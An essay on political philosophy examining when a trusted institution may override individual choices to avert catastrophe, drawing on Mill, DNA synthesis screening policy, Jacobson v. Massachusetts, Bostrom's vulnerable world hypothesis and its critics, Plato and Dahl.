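# Whether a trusted institution should override individual choices to prevent catastrophe

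## What it means to override a choice

Institutions sometimes stop people from doing what they have decided to do, as when a city fines a man who refuses a vaccine or a laboratory supplier turns down an order. Political philosophers have long argued about when an institution may do this, and for most of that time they considered harms to one person or a few. A newer form of the dispute is about whether a trusted institution should have the power to block choices that could ruin a civilization. Supporters argue that nobody could undo the worst of these choices. Opponents answer that an institution strong enough to block them could do irreparable harm itself, and that nobody is fit to run it. Others would accept the power, but only within limits that someone outside the institution can enforce.

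### The terms

An *override* occurs when an institution blocks or replaces a choice that a person, company or state would otherwise make. Even insistent advice is not an override, because the listener can ignore it. A *guardian* is a person, body or machine with the power to override others for their protection or for everyone's. Despite the name, a guardian need not be benevolent. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill recalled that people once saw their ruler as the king of the vultures, strong enough to keep the lesser vultures off the flock but just as inclined to feed on it.

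*Default authority* is the standing right to decide a matter unless someone else shows good reason to take the decision away. Mill considered all restraint an evil in itself, so on his view anyone who wants to interfere must justify it. Default authority can shift even when no one is refused. Suppose a shop that used to sell on request starts requiring a check before each sale. Even if every customer passes, the shop has gained default authority because customers now need its approval, whereas it used to need a reason to refuse them.

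*Catastrophe* means harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the death of a large share of humanity or a permanent tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers whether some future technology will make such devastation almost certain by default. It sets the minimum at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. *Irreversible harm* is harm that no later decision can repair. A vaccine that permanently disables one man does irreversible harm without causing a catastrophe, while a worldwide economic collapse could meet Bostrom's threshold and still end in recovery. Extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible, as would a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. An institution trusted to prevent catastrophe could therefore cause one by becoming such a tyranny.

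### Three grounds for an override

Overriding a person's choice for their own good is *paternalism*, which Mill rejected for adults. His *harm principle* holds that society may compel an adult only to keep him from harming others. People may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the bystander may seize him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

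Mill made exceptions to his rule against coercing people for their own good for children, people in no state to reflect, and what he called backward societies, where he thought despotism legitimate if it improved the people under it. That last exception is hard to limit, because someone has to judge which adults to treat as children, and that would most likely be the despot. Consent is a safer way to keep guidance from being paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, in which users authorize an AI system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those goals for them.

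Mill accepted direct harm to others as the ground for overriding a choice, though he considered it necessary but not sufficient. For example, a candidate who wins a job harms the one who loses it, and society rightly allows this. Mill also held that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing to commit a crime may intervene before it happens.

The remaining ground for overriding a choice is a small chance of enormous harm to everyone. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred million people has an expected toll of a hundred deaths, the same as an act certain to kill a hundred. Hardly anyone would hesitate to stop the act that is certain to kill. The case for stopping the other is much less obvious, because the person doing it will almost surely hurt nobody, probably has an ordinary purpose, and may not know of the danger.

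### A company that may refuse an order

The sale of synthetic DNA shows the problem in a single transaction. Laboratories order custom genetic sequences from companies, and a few of these sequences could help someone cause a deadly outbreak. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check in which the provider compares the order with lists of dangerous material, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fulfills, delays or rejects the order. Many of the large companies screen orders voluntarily.

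The company therefore decides first, increasingly with a government behind it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under an executive order, which a second order reversed in mid-2025. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials then called for a legal mandate in an *Open Letter* (2026), published in June by the biotechnology magazine GEN. On November 5, 2026, the government issued a new policy. It requires researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA from officially approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays a report from the journal *Science*. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days. Only Congress can extend it to everyone else,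 according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security group.

Screening is not paternalism, because it protects the public at large and the customer benefits only as a member of that public. Its two kinds of mistake harm different people. A *false alarm*, which blocks a harmless order, can delay or end the customer's project and may harm patients who would have gained from the research. A *missed danger*, which releases a catastrophic order, harms strangers who had no part in the sale. The company loses a sale with each false alarm but would bear only a small share of the harm from a missed danger, which is one reason to doubt that a firm left alone will screen strictly enough. Giving the decision to a regulator does not remove the problem of conflicting interests. Hopkins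 (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that the industry itself supports codified rules, and lists among the policy challenges regulatory *capture*, in which a guardian's powers are taken over to serve people or aims other than those it was created to serve.

### Why catastrophic risk strains the harm principle

Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons. He thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But most buyers want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He accepted compulsory labels, since no buyer could wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He settled on a register in which the seller would record the time of the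 sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the stated purpose. This would hardly burden honest buyers, but it would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

The signatories of the June letter want recordkeeping as well as screening, so their proposal keeps Mill's register. A register alone would not be enough, because it deters only people who fear being caught and helps the police find the others only after somebody has died. After a catastrophe there may be no police to consult it, and some of the people most worth stopping do not care whether they are caught. The guardian therefore has to act before the harm, on much weaker evidence than the sight of someone evidently preparing a crime.

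Weak evidence about a rare danger means that the guardian will mostly stop the innocent. Let *p* be the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that the screen catches, and *f* the share of harmless orders that it stops by mistake. The chance that a stopped order was dangerous is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a hypothetical example, one order in a million is dangerous, and the screen catches 99 percent of dangerous orders but wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. The formula then gives about one in ten thousand, meaning that the company turns away roughly ten thousand harmless customers for every dangerous one. If the screen wrongly stopped only 0.1 percent of harmless orders, the company would still turn away about a thousand harmless customers for every dangerous one.

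The harm principle does not forbid this. Mill wrote of "damage, or probability of damage" to others, and he set no minimum for the probability. Without a minimum, the principle stops protecting anyone once the feared harm is large enough. Mill warned that governments abuse the power to prevent more readily than the power to punish, because an official can fairly describe almost any legitimate act as making some crime easier. An official who argues this way about murder soon looks absurd, but when the feared harm is the end of civilization, a very small probability multiplied by a very large loss can seem to justify stopping nearly anything. A defender of screening can fairly reply that Mill's own test for the register was whether it put any material obstacle in front of honest buyers, and that a check which clears them within the hour passes. That seems right, so the case for screening depends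 on how often the company raises false alarms and how quickly it corrects them.

### Degrees of override

How much justification an override needs also depends on how much it takes away.

| Degree | What the institution does | What the chooser keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | States the danger | The whole choice | Mill's label on the poison bottle |
| Licensing | Admits only approved people to an activity | The choice, once approved | A publican whose license the authorities can withdraw |
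| Refusing to supply | Withholds one means to an end | Other means to the same end | The DNA company's rejected order |
| Monitoring | Watches and records | The choice, under observation | Mill's register of poison sales |
| Prohibition | Bans the act and punishes it | Obedience or the penalty | The Maine Law, a 19th-century American ban on alcohol |
| Detention | Confines the person | Very little until release | Quarantine aboard a ship |
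| General rule | Decides public matters as a whole, with no way for the governed to remove it | Whatever the rulers allow | What the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship |

A warning does not strictly override the choice of the person who receives it, but a law that requires a warning label overrides the seller's. The rows are also only roughly in order. One supplier's refusal is a nuisance, but it amounts to prohibition if every supplier does the same. Mill similarly argued that a tax meant solely to make drink harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. Watching an entire population for decades could be a heavier imposition than confining one traveler for a week.

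Whom an override targets matters, as well as how severe it is. Mill would have let the law penalize a man for being drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk. This is harsh, but it is based on something the man did. An institution that overrides choices to prevent a catastrophe can seldom point to anything comparable that the people it restricts have done.

### A bounded override: *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*

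In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A state statute required local boards of health to mandate vaccination whenever they judged it necessary for public health or safety, and set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused. The Cambridge board ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1, 1897 to get a free vaccination. A resident named Jacobson refused and offered to prove that vaccination sometimes injures or kills, that it had caused him long suffering as a child, and that his son had also reacted badly. The trial court excluded this evidence as immaterial and fined him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 7–2 in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

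Justice Harlan, who wrote the opinion, justified the law by a community's right to defend itself against an epidemic, and so by the protection of others rather than Jacobson's own good. He compared Jacobson to a citizen who arrives on a ship where there has been yellow fever. Officials may quarantine such a person, although he seems perfectly well, until inspection shows that the danger of contagion has passed. Harlan had already moved some way from Mill's example of a person evidently preparing to commit a crime, because Jacobson was apparently healthy and might never have infected anyone.

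*The Legacy of Jacobson v Massachusetts (2005)*, a centenary article in a public health journal, sums up the decision as the view that individual freedom must sometimes yield to the common welfare. Justice Harlan's opinion attached conditions to that view. The legislature had required vaccination only where a local board found it necessary, and in Cambridge smallpox was present and increasing. The penalty was a small fine, and only someone who did not pay it could be jailed. Harlan presumed that the statute exempted adults whose health made vaccination dangerous. He also said that judges could strike down a health law with no real or substantial relation to its purpose, or step in if officials applied one in an arbitrary and oppressive way.

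These conditions governed when and how the board could act, but they offered much less protection against its being wrong. Harlan held that the legislature, not a court or jury, should choose between medical theories, and he quoted with approval a New York ruling that a law may rest on common belief even though science may later refute it. Data on smallpox did exist by then. A footnote to the opinion cites an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870–71, in which 46.3 percent of the unvaccinated and 1.77 percent of the vaccinated fell ill. No such figures exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a court that deferred to a guardian against one would have much less evidence to rely on.

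### Two ways to lose by giving up authority

Some people believe that giving up default authority leads to catastrophe, but this can mean opposite things depending on who gives it up.

If a government renounces any power to intervene in DNA sales, and every company sells on request, everyone's safety depends on the most reckless person with the means to do harm. Careful companies cannot make up for this because, as ChinaTalk observes, a single under-regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. Harlan reasoned in the same way. He wrote that the legislature could not properly "abdicate its function" of guarding public health, and that if one person could refuse, anyone could, which would leave a whole population's safety subject to one resident's notions. On this argument, people are overruled even when an institution stands aside, because the reckless actor then decides for everyone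 else without asking them. The argument does not show, however, that an institution that intervenes will do so well.

A population that hands its decisions to a guardian it cannot dismiss is in much the same position as the man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery, even if the guardian is not cruel. The law ordinarily respects a voluntary choice because it is evidence of what the chooser wants, and because he can later choose differently. The man who sells himself gives up his later choices, so his staying a slave doesn't show that he wants to be one. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free." He also thought that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, on juries and in local government, and that a free constitution cannot last without those habits. He believed that a state that took over most of a country's business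 would do more damage the better it ran things, because it would draw the most able people into its service and leave the public looking to it for direction.

*Delegation* means giving experts a decision while keeping the power to take it back. Massachusetts delegated decisions to its boards of health, since the legislature that passed the statute could repeal it. Within about three years, the federal government made screening a condition of funding, dropped the condition, and then imposed another. These reversals showed that the government could still change the decision, whatever their effect on biosecurity. Mill's worry applies to a guardian that holds its powers under an equally revocable law, but has absorbed so much of the country's skill that nobody outside it could do the work if the law were repealed.

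## The case for an institution that can override

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government, each free to do whatever seemed necessary to stay alive. Even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so nobody was safe, and even peaceful people had as much reason as anyone to strike first. Hobbes concluded that people could escape this danger only by submitting to a common power strong enough to keep them all in awe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among the seventeenth-century absolutists, who wanted a strong centralized state to guard against chaos.

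Most people now live under a government that can override individual choices. It does not stop every murder, but society survives the ones it misses because each murderer kills few people. Bostrom asks what happens if technology lets one person kill many, and he makes a detailed case for institutions that could stop anyone from doing so.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

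Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might look like. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard instead realizes anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

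In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard has to keep other physicists from publishing, but he cannot persuade them without explaining the danger, and each explanation spreads the secret. Perhaps he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt to act, as they did in reality, and the government shuts every university physics department. The expelled physicists try to work out why, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. After a few cities are destroyed, governments use paid informants, house raids and executions on the spot to try to confiscate glass and batteries, which can be used to make the bomb. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any more, and the survivors' descendants face the same danger as soon as they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

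Although the story is no evidence that such a device is possible, it shows how much of the safety of the nuclear age came from a fact of physics that nobody chose, which is that nuclear bombs require scarce materials. Governments have kept the bomb to nine states partly because they could guard those materials.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. Three features define this condition. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their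 vital security interests are at stake. Finally, many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, while a few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. This threshold is high, since the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent at most. He set it below extinction because he wants to know how bad things must get before someone who distrusts surveillance would accept much more of it, and he thinks the occasional destruction of a whole region would be bad enough.

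He sorts the ways a civilization can be vulnerable into four types.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Global governance |
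| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm it by 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, if everyone who could use the technology shares it |

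A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

Type 0 is the difficult case for anyone who wants such an institution, because even unlimited power to override would not help if the institution's own experts had approved the catastrophic experiment. Before the first nuclear test, the Manhattan Project's scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, scientists preparing the Castle Bravo test calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would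 not contribute to the reaction. If the mistake had been in the calculation about the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct it.

### Why the milder remedies are not enough

Stopping technological development would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls *differential technological development*. This could delay the danger, but it fails if protection against some weapon remains much harder to develop than the weapon.

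Secrecy fails because someone else will eventually make the same discovery, and because a secret known to many people lasts only until one of them thinks it should come out (a case of what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse). Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for glass. Deterrence works only on people who mind being caught. Bostrom grants that each of these measures helps in some cases, but he claims that none works in every case and that nobody can know in advance which case is coming.

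Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of would-be destroyers, would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that a new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could fall anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be destroyers saves civilization only if the number needed is between half the old total and the full old total. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere within four orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is log₁₀2 / 4, or about 7.5 percent.

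This leaves two capacities that Bostrom thinks a general defense requires. The first is *preventive policing*, the monitoring and interception needed to stop a destructive act before it happens. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse.

### Eight thousand people

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. To kill 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, they would have to kill an average of 150,000 each, which is within reach of anyone who can destroy a large city. They could do this without conspiring or even knowing of one another.

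The estimate is a guess, which Bostrom defends by arguing that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, among enough people, some will do almost anything out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He also notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But not everyone willing to destroy a city would try, and many who tried would be incompetent. The number of serious attempts could therefore be far below 8,000, even if Bostrom is right about motives.

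How reliable the police must be depends on the weapon. Against a pathogen that needs only one release, they must stop every attempt. If they stop each attempt independently with probability *r*, the chance that none of *n* attempts succeeds is *rⁿ*. With 8,000 attempts and *r* at 99.9 percent, a rate no police force achieves against murder, that chance is about 0.03 percent. At 99.99 percent, it is about 45 percent. With only 80 attempts, however, 99.9 percent is enough to make the chance about 92 percent. People who doubt that many would try to end the world are therefore disputing *n*, which determines how much policing the argument calls for.

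### Watching everyone and governing states

Bostrom describes what very intensive policing might look like in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", which uses deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that streams encrypted video and audio to the cloud. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. It passes anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers.

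He reckons that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world population for less than 1 percent of world GDP. That comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of the current cost, and it leaves out what people would lose by living under such a system.

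Even a perfectly run Panopticon would work only against some weapons. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent behavior. His own example, a bomb made from glass, metal and batteries, is a hard case because people handle those materials all day. An officer would either miss bombs or stop huge numbers of harmless people. Bostrom suspects that the public would tolerate these stops, at least after an attack. He expects strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if a few great cities lay in ruins.

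Policing within states does not stop a government that has reasons to strike first, and it fails everywhere if one country declines to do it. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, however admirable it was otherwise. Other states would have grounds to complain because a pathogen released there could kill their people too. A global institution could order every state to dismantle its dangerous weapons and send inspectors to check, perhaps keeping a nuclear arsenal of its own in case a state cheated.

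Under Bostrom's hypothesis, this global power could be a single superpower, democratic or not, as long as it could impose its will on everyone in a dire enough emergency. The argument therefore establishes the need for a strong power but gives no reason to expect that power to be trustworthy.

### Building the capacity before the danger appears

A natural reply is that governments could wait to build the Panopticon until someone discovers an easy way to destroy cities. Nobody would have to live with it in the meantime.

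Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a surveillance system after a dangerous discovery. A biology laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to commit mass murder, leaving governments days or hours to respond. The system would take many years to build, and international agreement could take longer still. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a danger. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced that danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a more successful case, the Montreal Protocol, under which states dealt with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

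He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", and that this is a risk even if nobody intends to use them. Technical and institutional safeguards might reduce the risk, though he leaves open how well they would work. He also suggests that building the system carefully in calm times could make tyranny less likely, by preventing frightened governments from rushing through a worse system during a crisis. That is possible, but it is just as easy to imagine a frightened government later misusing the carefully built system.

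Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh, and he says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The reason supports the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve disputes between states that could devastate civilization, but not every use of power. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, and he writes very little about the drawbacks, such as the chance that a captured world government would never permit an alternative, because he considers them well known.

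### Arguments from duty, human nature and legitimacy

Other writers have reached similar conclusions without a black ball. The philosopher Hans Jonas started from what the living owe to future generations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he set out a duty never to gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas wanted people to give forecasts of doom priority over forecasts of bliss, because predictions about technology are unreliable and everything is at stake. Jonas thought people had to cultivate fear for those not yet born, since it does not arise on its own as Hobbes's fear of violent death does.

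Jonas worried less about sudden nuclear war than about a slow catastrophe caused by rising production, consumption and population. Avoiding it would take austerity, and he saw advantages in autocracy, since a ruler can impose sacrifices that voters would refuse. He had in mind a benign tyranny, and even raised the possibility of mass deception, citing the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*. Dinneen defends him against the charge of eco-authoritarianism by reading these passages as part of the cultivation of fear, a warning meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily while they still could.

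If Jonas did mean it as a recommendation, his own rule counts against him. He wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, and he saw the ability to take responsibility as part of what distinguishes human beings. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, one of the critics Dinneen discusses, finds it self-contradictory to coerce people into a responsibility that should arise from freedom. Jonas's rule also gives no reason to ignore the forecast of doom that benign tyrannies do not stay benign.

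In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future, while their technology can now harm everyone for generations. Voters share these limits, which makes liberal democracies slow to deal with problems such as climate change. Persson and Savulescu accept more state surveillance but also want research into *moral enhancement*, which would make people more altruistic and just through biomedical means as well as education. Compulsory enhancement would intrude further than Bostrom's freedom tag, because it would change what people want as well as what they can do.

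Bostrom gives a reason to think that moral enhancement would accomplish little directly. He imagines an act that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world. Doubling people's altruism, so that they held out until the saving reached 2 percent instead of 1, would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those figures. In a note citing Persson and Savulescu, he grants that slightly kinder people might still be more willing to cooperate, and so to support stronger institutions.

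Most theorists hold that a government is legitimate only if it is democratic or respects basic rights. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that legitimacy also depends on keeping people safe. A government can meet both conditions in normal times, but in an emergency it may have to choose between them. Severe limits on movement and association became legitimate during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Mittiga considers climate change an even graver threat to public safety. He concludes that legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian approach to it. He finds this unsettling and treats it as a reason to act on the climate early, before a crisis arises that only authoritarian power could resolve.

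ZNetwork's *Eco-Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* accepts Mittiga's terms but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that Western states have failed to enact meaningful climate policies because they are not properly democratic, so the remedy is more democracy. The disagreement is partly about what caused this failure. Mittiga's argument also has to assume that an authoritarian government would use its power to cut emissions, and an emergency does not guarantee that it would.

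Climate change also supports a much smaller override than a doomsday pathogen does. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, that governments can penalize polluters afterward, and that a few polluters who escape punishment do little harm. A state trying to limit warming needs power over fuels and factories, and perhaps over other states, but it doesn't need to make everyone wear a camera.

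### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thought it one-sided to look for new benefits of governance while treating its drawbacks as already known. Far stronger government might also go wrong in new ways, he argued, and somebody ought to look for them. He also cited lawyers' warning against legislating from extreme cases, "bad cases make bad law", and doubted that policymakers handle extreme scenarios well.

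Hanson also asked for data. Many people in technology had been saying that small groups could do ever more damage with bombs, germs or computers, but he had not seen anyone plot this trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had charted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

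This is a good answer to anyone who claims the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who is worried about a single discovery. Nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1944. Still, Bostrom ties the strength of his argument to the probability of the hypothesis, and without a trend there is little evidence for estimating that probability.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) examines why people disagree so much about the hypothesis. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, contrasts it with a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He believed something like this for most of his life, and he thinks many technologists still treat it as obvious without having argued for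 it. He asks them whether cheap, easy "recipes for ruin" will ever exist.

Intuition is a poor guide to whether a catastrophic technology is possible. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but he uses the example to show that a world could seem safe until someone understood it well enough to destroy it.

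Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. This makes it an uncomfortable basis for a permanent institution. However many decades passed without a disaster, a catastrophic technology might still be invented, so those who hold emergency powers could always say that the emergency is yet to come. Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's solution, and suspects that there are other ways out. He nevertheless proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Nobody has yet shown that such a system is possible, but Nielsen finds some hope in the fact that most surveillance systems so far have had little outside oversight or competition,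 which leaves obvious improvements to try.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković offers two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. He objects to treating invention as a blind draw, and one of his proposals is to map the "tech tree", the way technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He observes that a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, because he understands well enough how the parts fit together. The comparison makes mapping look easier than it is, since mechanics work on cars that somebody has already designed. A good map would also be dangerous to publish, and Bostrom had already noted that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing hazardous information.

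Ćirković also proposes studying the apocalyptic residual and shrinking it. He suggests that totalitarianism creates many of its members, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance increases oppression, and oppression makes more people want to destroy the world, the Panopticon could add to the danger it was built to contain. A novel is not evidence for this effect, and Ćirković calls for research rather than claiming to have measured it. But the effect would not have to be large to matter. If the police stop 99.99 percent of attempts, and surveillance doubles the number of attempts from 8,000 to 16,000, the chance that nobody succeeds drops from about 45 percent to about 20 percent.

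### Whether narrow measures would do

Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. They could also license amateur genetic engineering, require background checks for work in certain laboratories, track key equipment and protect whistleblowers. As long as a dangerous technique takes rare expertise, screening the staff of the relevant laboratories might for several years keep it from people who would misuse it. These measures override the choices of far fewer people than a Panopticon would, and a legislature could repeal any of them separately. Bostrom cautions that they protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

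Whether they are enough depends on whether the dangerous technology has a bottleneck, meaning a material, machine or skill that few people have and that a government can guard. The bomb made of glass and metal has no bottleneck, but real nuclear weapons do. When Bostrom wrote, 73 years after Nagasaki, he knew of no non-state group believed to have ever possessed one. For engineered pathogens, the bottleneck is the companies that sell synthetic DNA. It is weaker than the nuclear one, and will weaken further if capable DNA synthesis machines become cheap enough to own at home.

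Universal surveillance is therefore worth considering only for weapons that lack a bottleneck but still take visible preparation. Guarding a bottleneck, where one exists, costs less and leaves nearly everyone alone. If the preparations look like ordinary life, even the freedom officers would miss them. Nobody knows how many possible technologies meet both conditions, and Bostrom does not estimate the number. If none do, a government would lose nothing by relying on narrow measures. But if even one does, and the warning really is only a few days, that government would have no time to build a surveillance system.

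## The case against guardians, and against surrendering authority to them

Critics of guardianship doubt that anyone is fit to hold a power as strong as the one Bostrom describes, even if civilization needs it. Some add that handing over the authority would itself risk a catastrophe, because a population that gives it to the wrong people may never get it back. These objections are separate because a guardian's fitness at first doesn't determine whether people can dismiss it later.

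### Plato's guardians

Plato made the classic case for guardians in the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. He thought that governing was a skill like navigation, so a city should put people who had mastered it in charge. He compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one man who studies the stars and winds as a useless stargazer.

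Plato's rulers would study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend fifteen years in lesser posts. The best of them would begin to rule at fifty. To keep them honest, Plato denied them private property and families of their own. He also expected them to govern reluctantly, since they would rather be doing philosophy. His case therefore depends on the claims that some people can come to know what is good for everyone, and that the right upbringing will make them pursue it.

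### Dahl's test: nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Robert Dahl chose nuclear weapons as the policy area where guardians would have the best claim to rule, because few subjects are as complex and no other decision could harm so many people. He published the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and condensed it for a lecture in Chile the same year, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He took guardianship seriously, noting that Confucius had held a similar view a century before Plato and that Lenin's party claimed to rule by its special knowledge of history. Dahl did not think the idea's abuse by brutal regimes refuted it, since the same reasoning would also refute democratic ideas.

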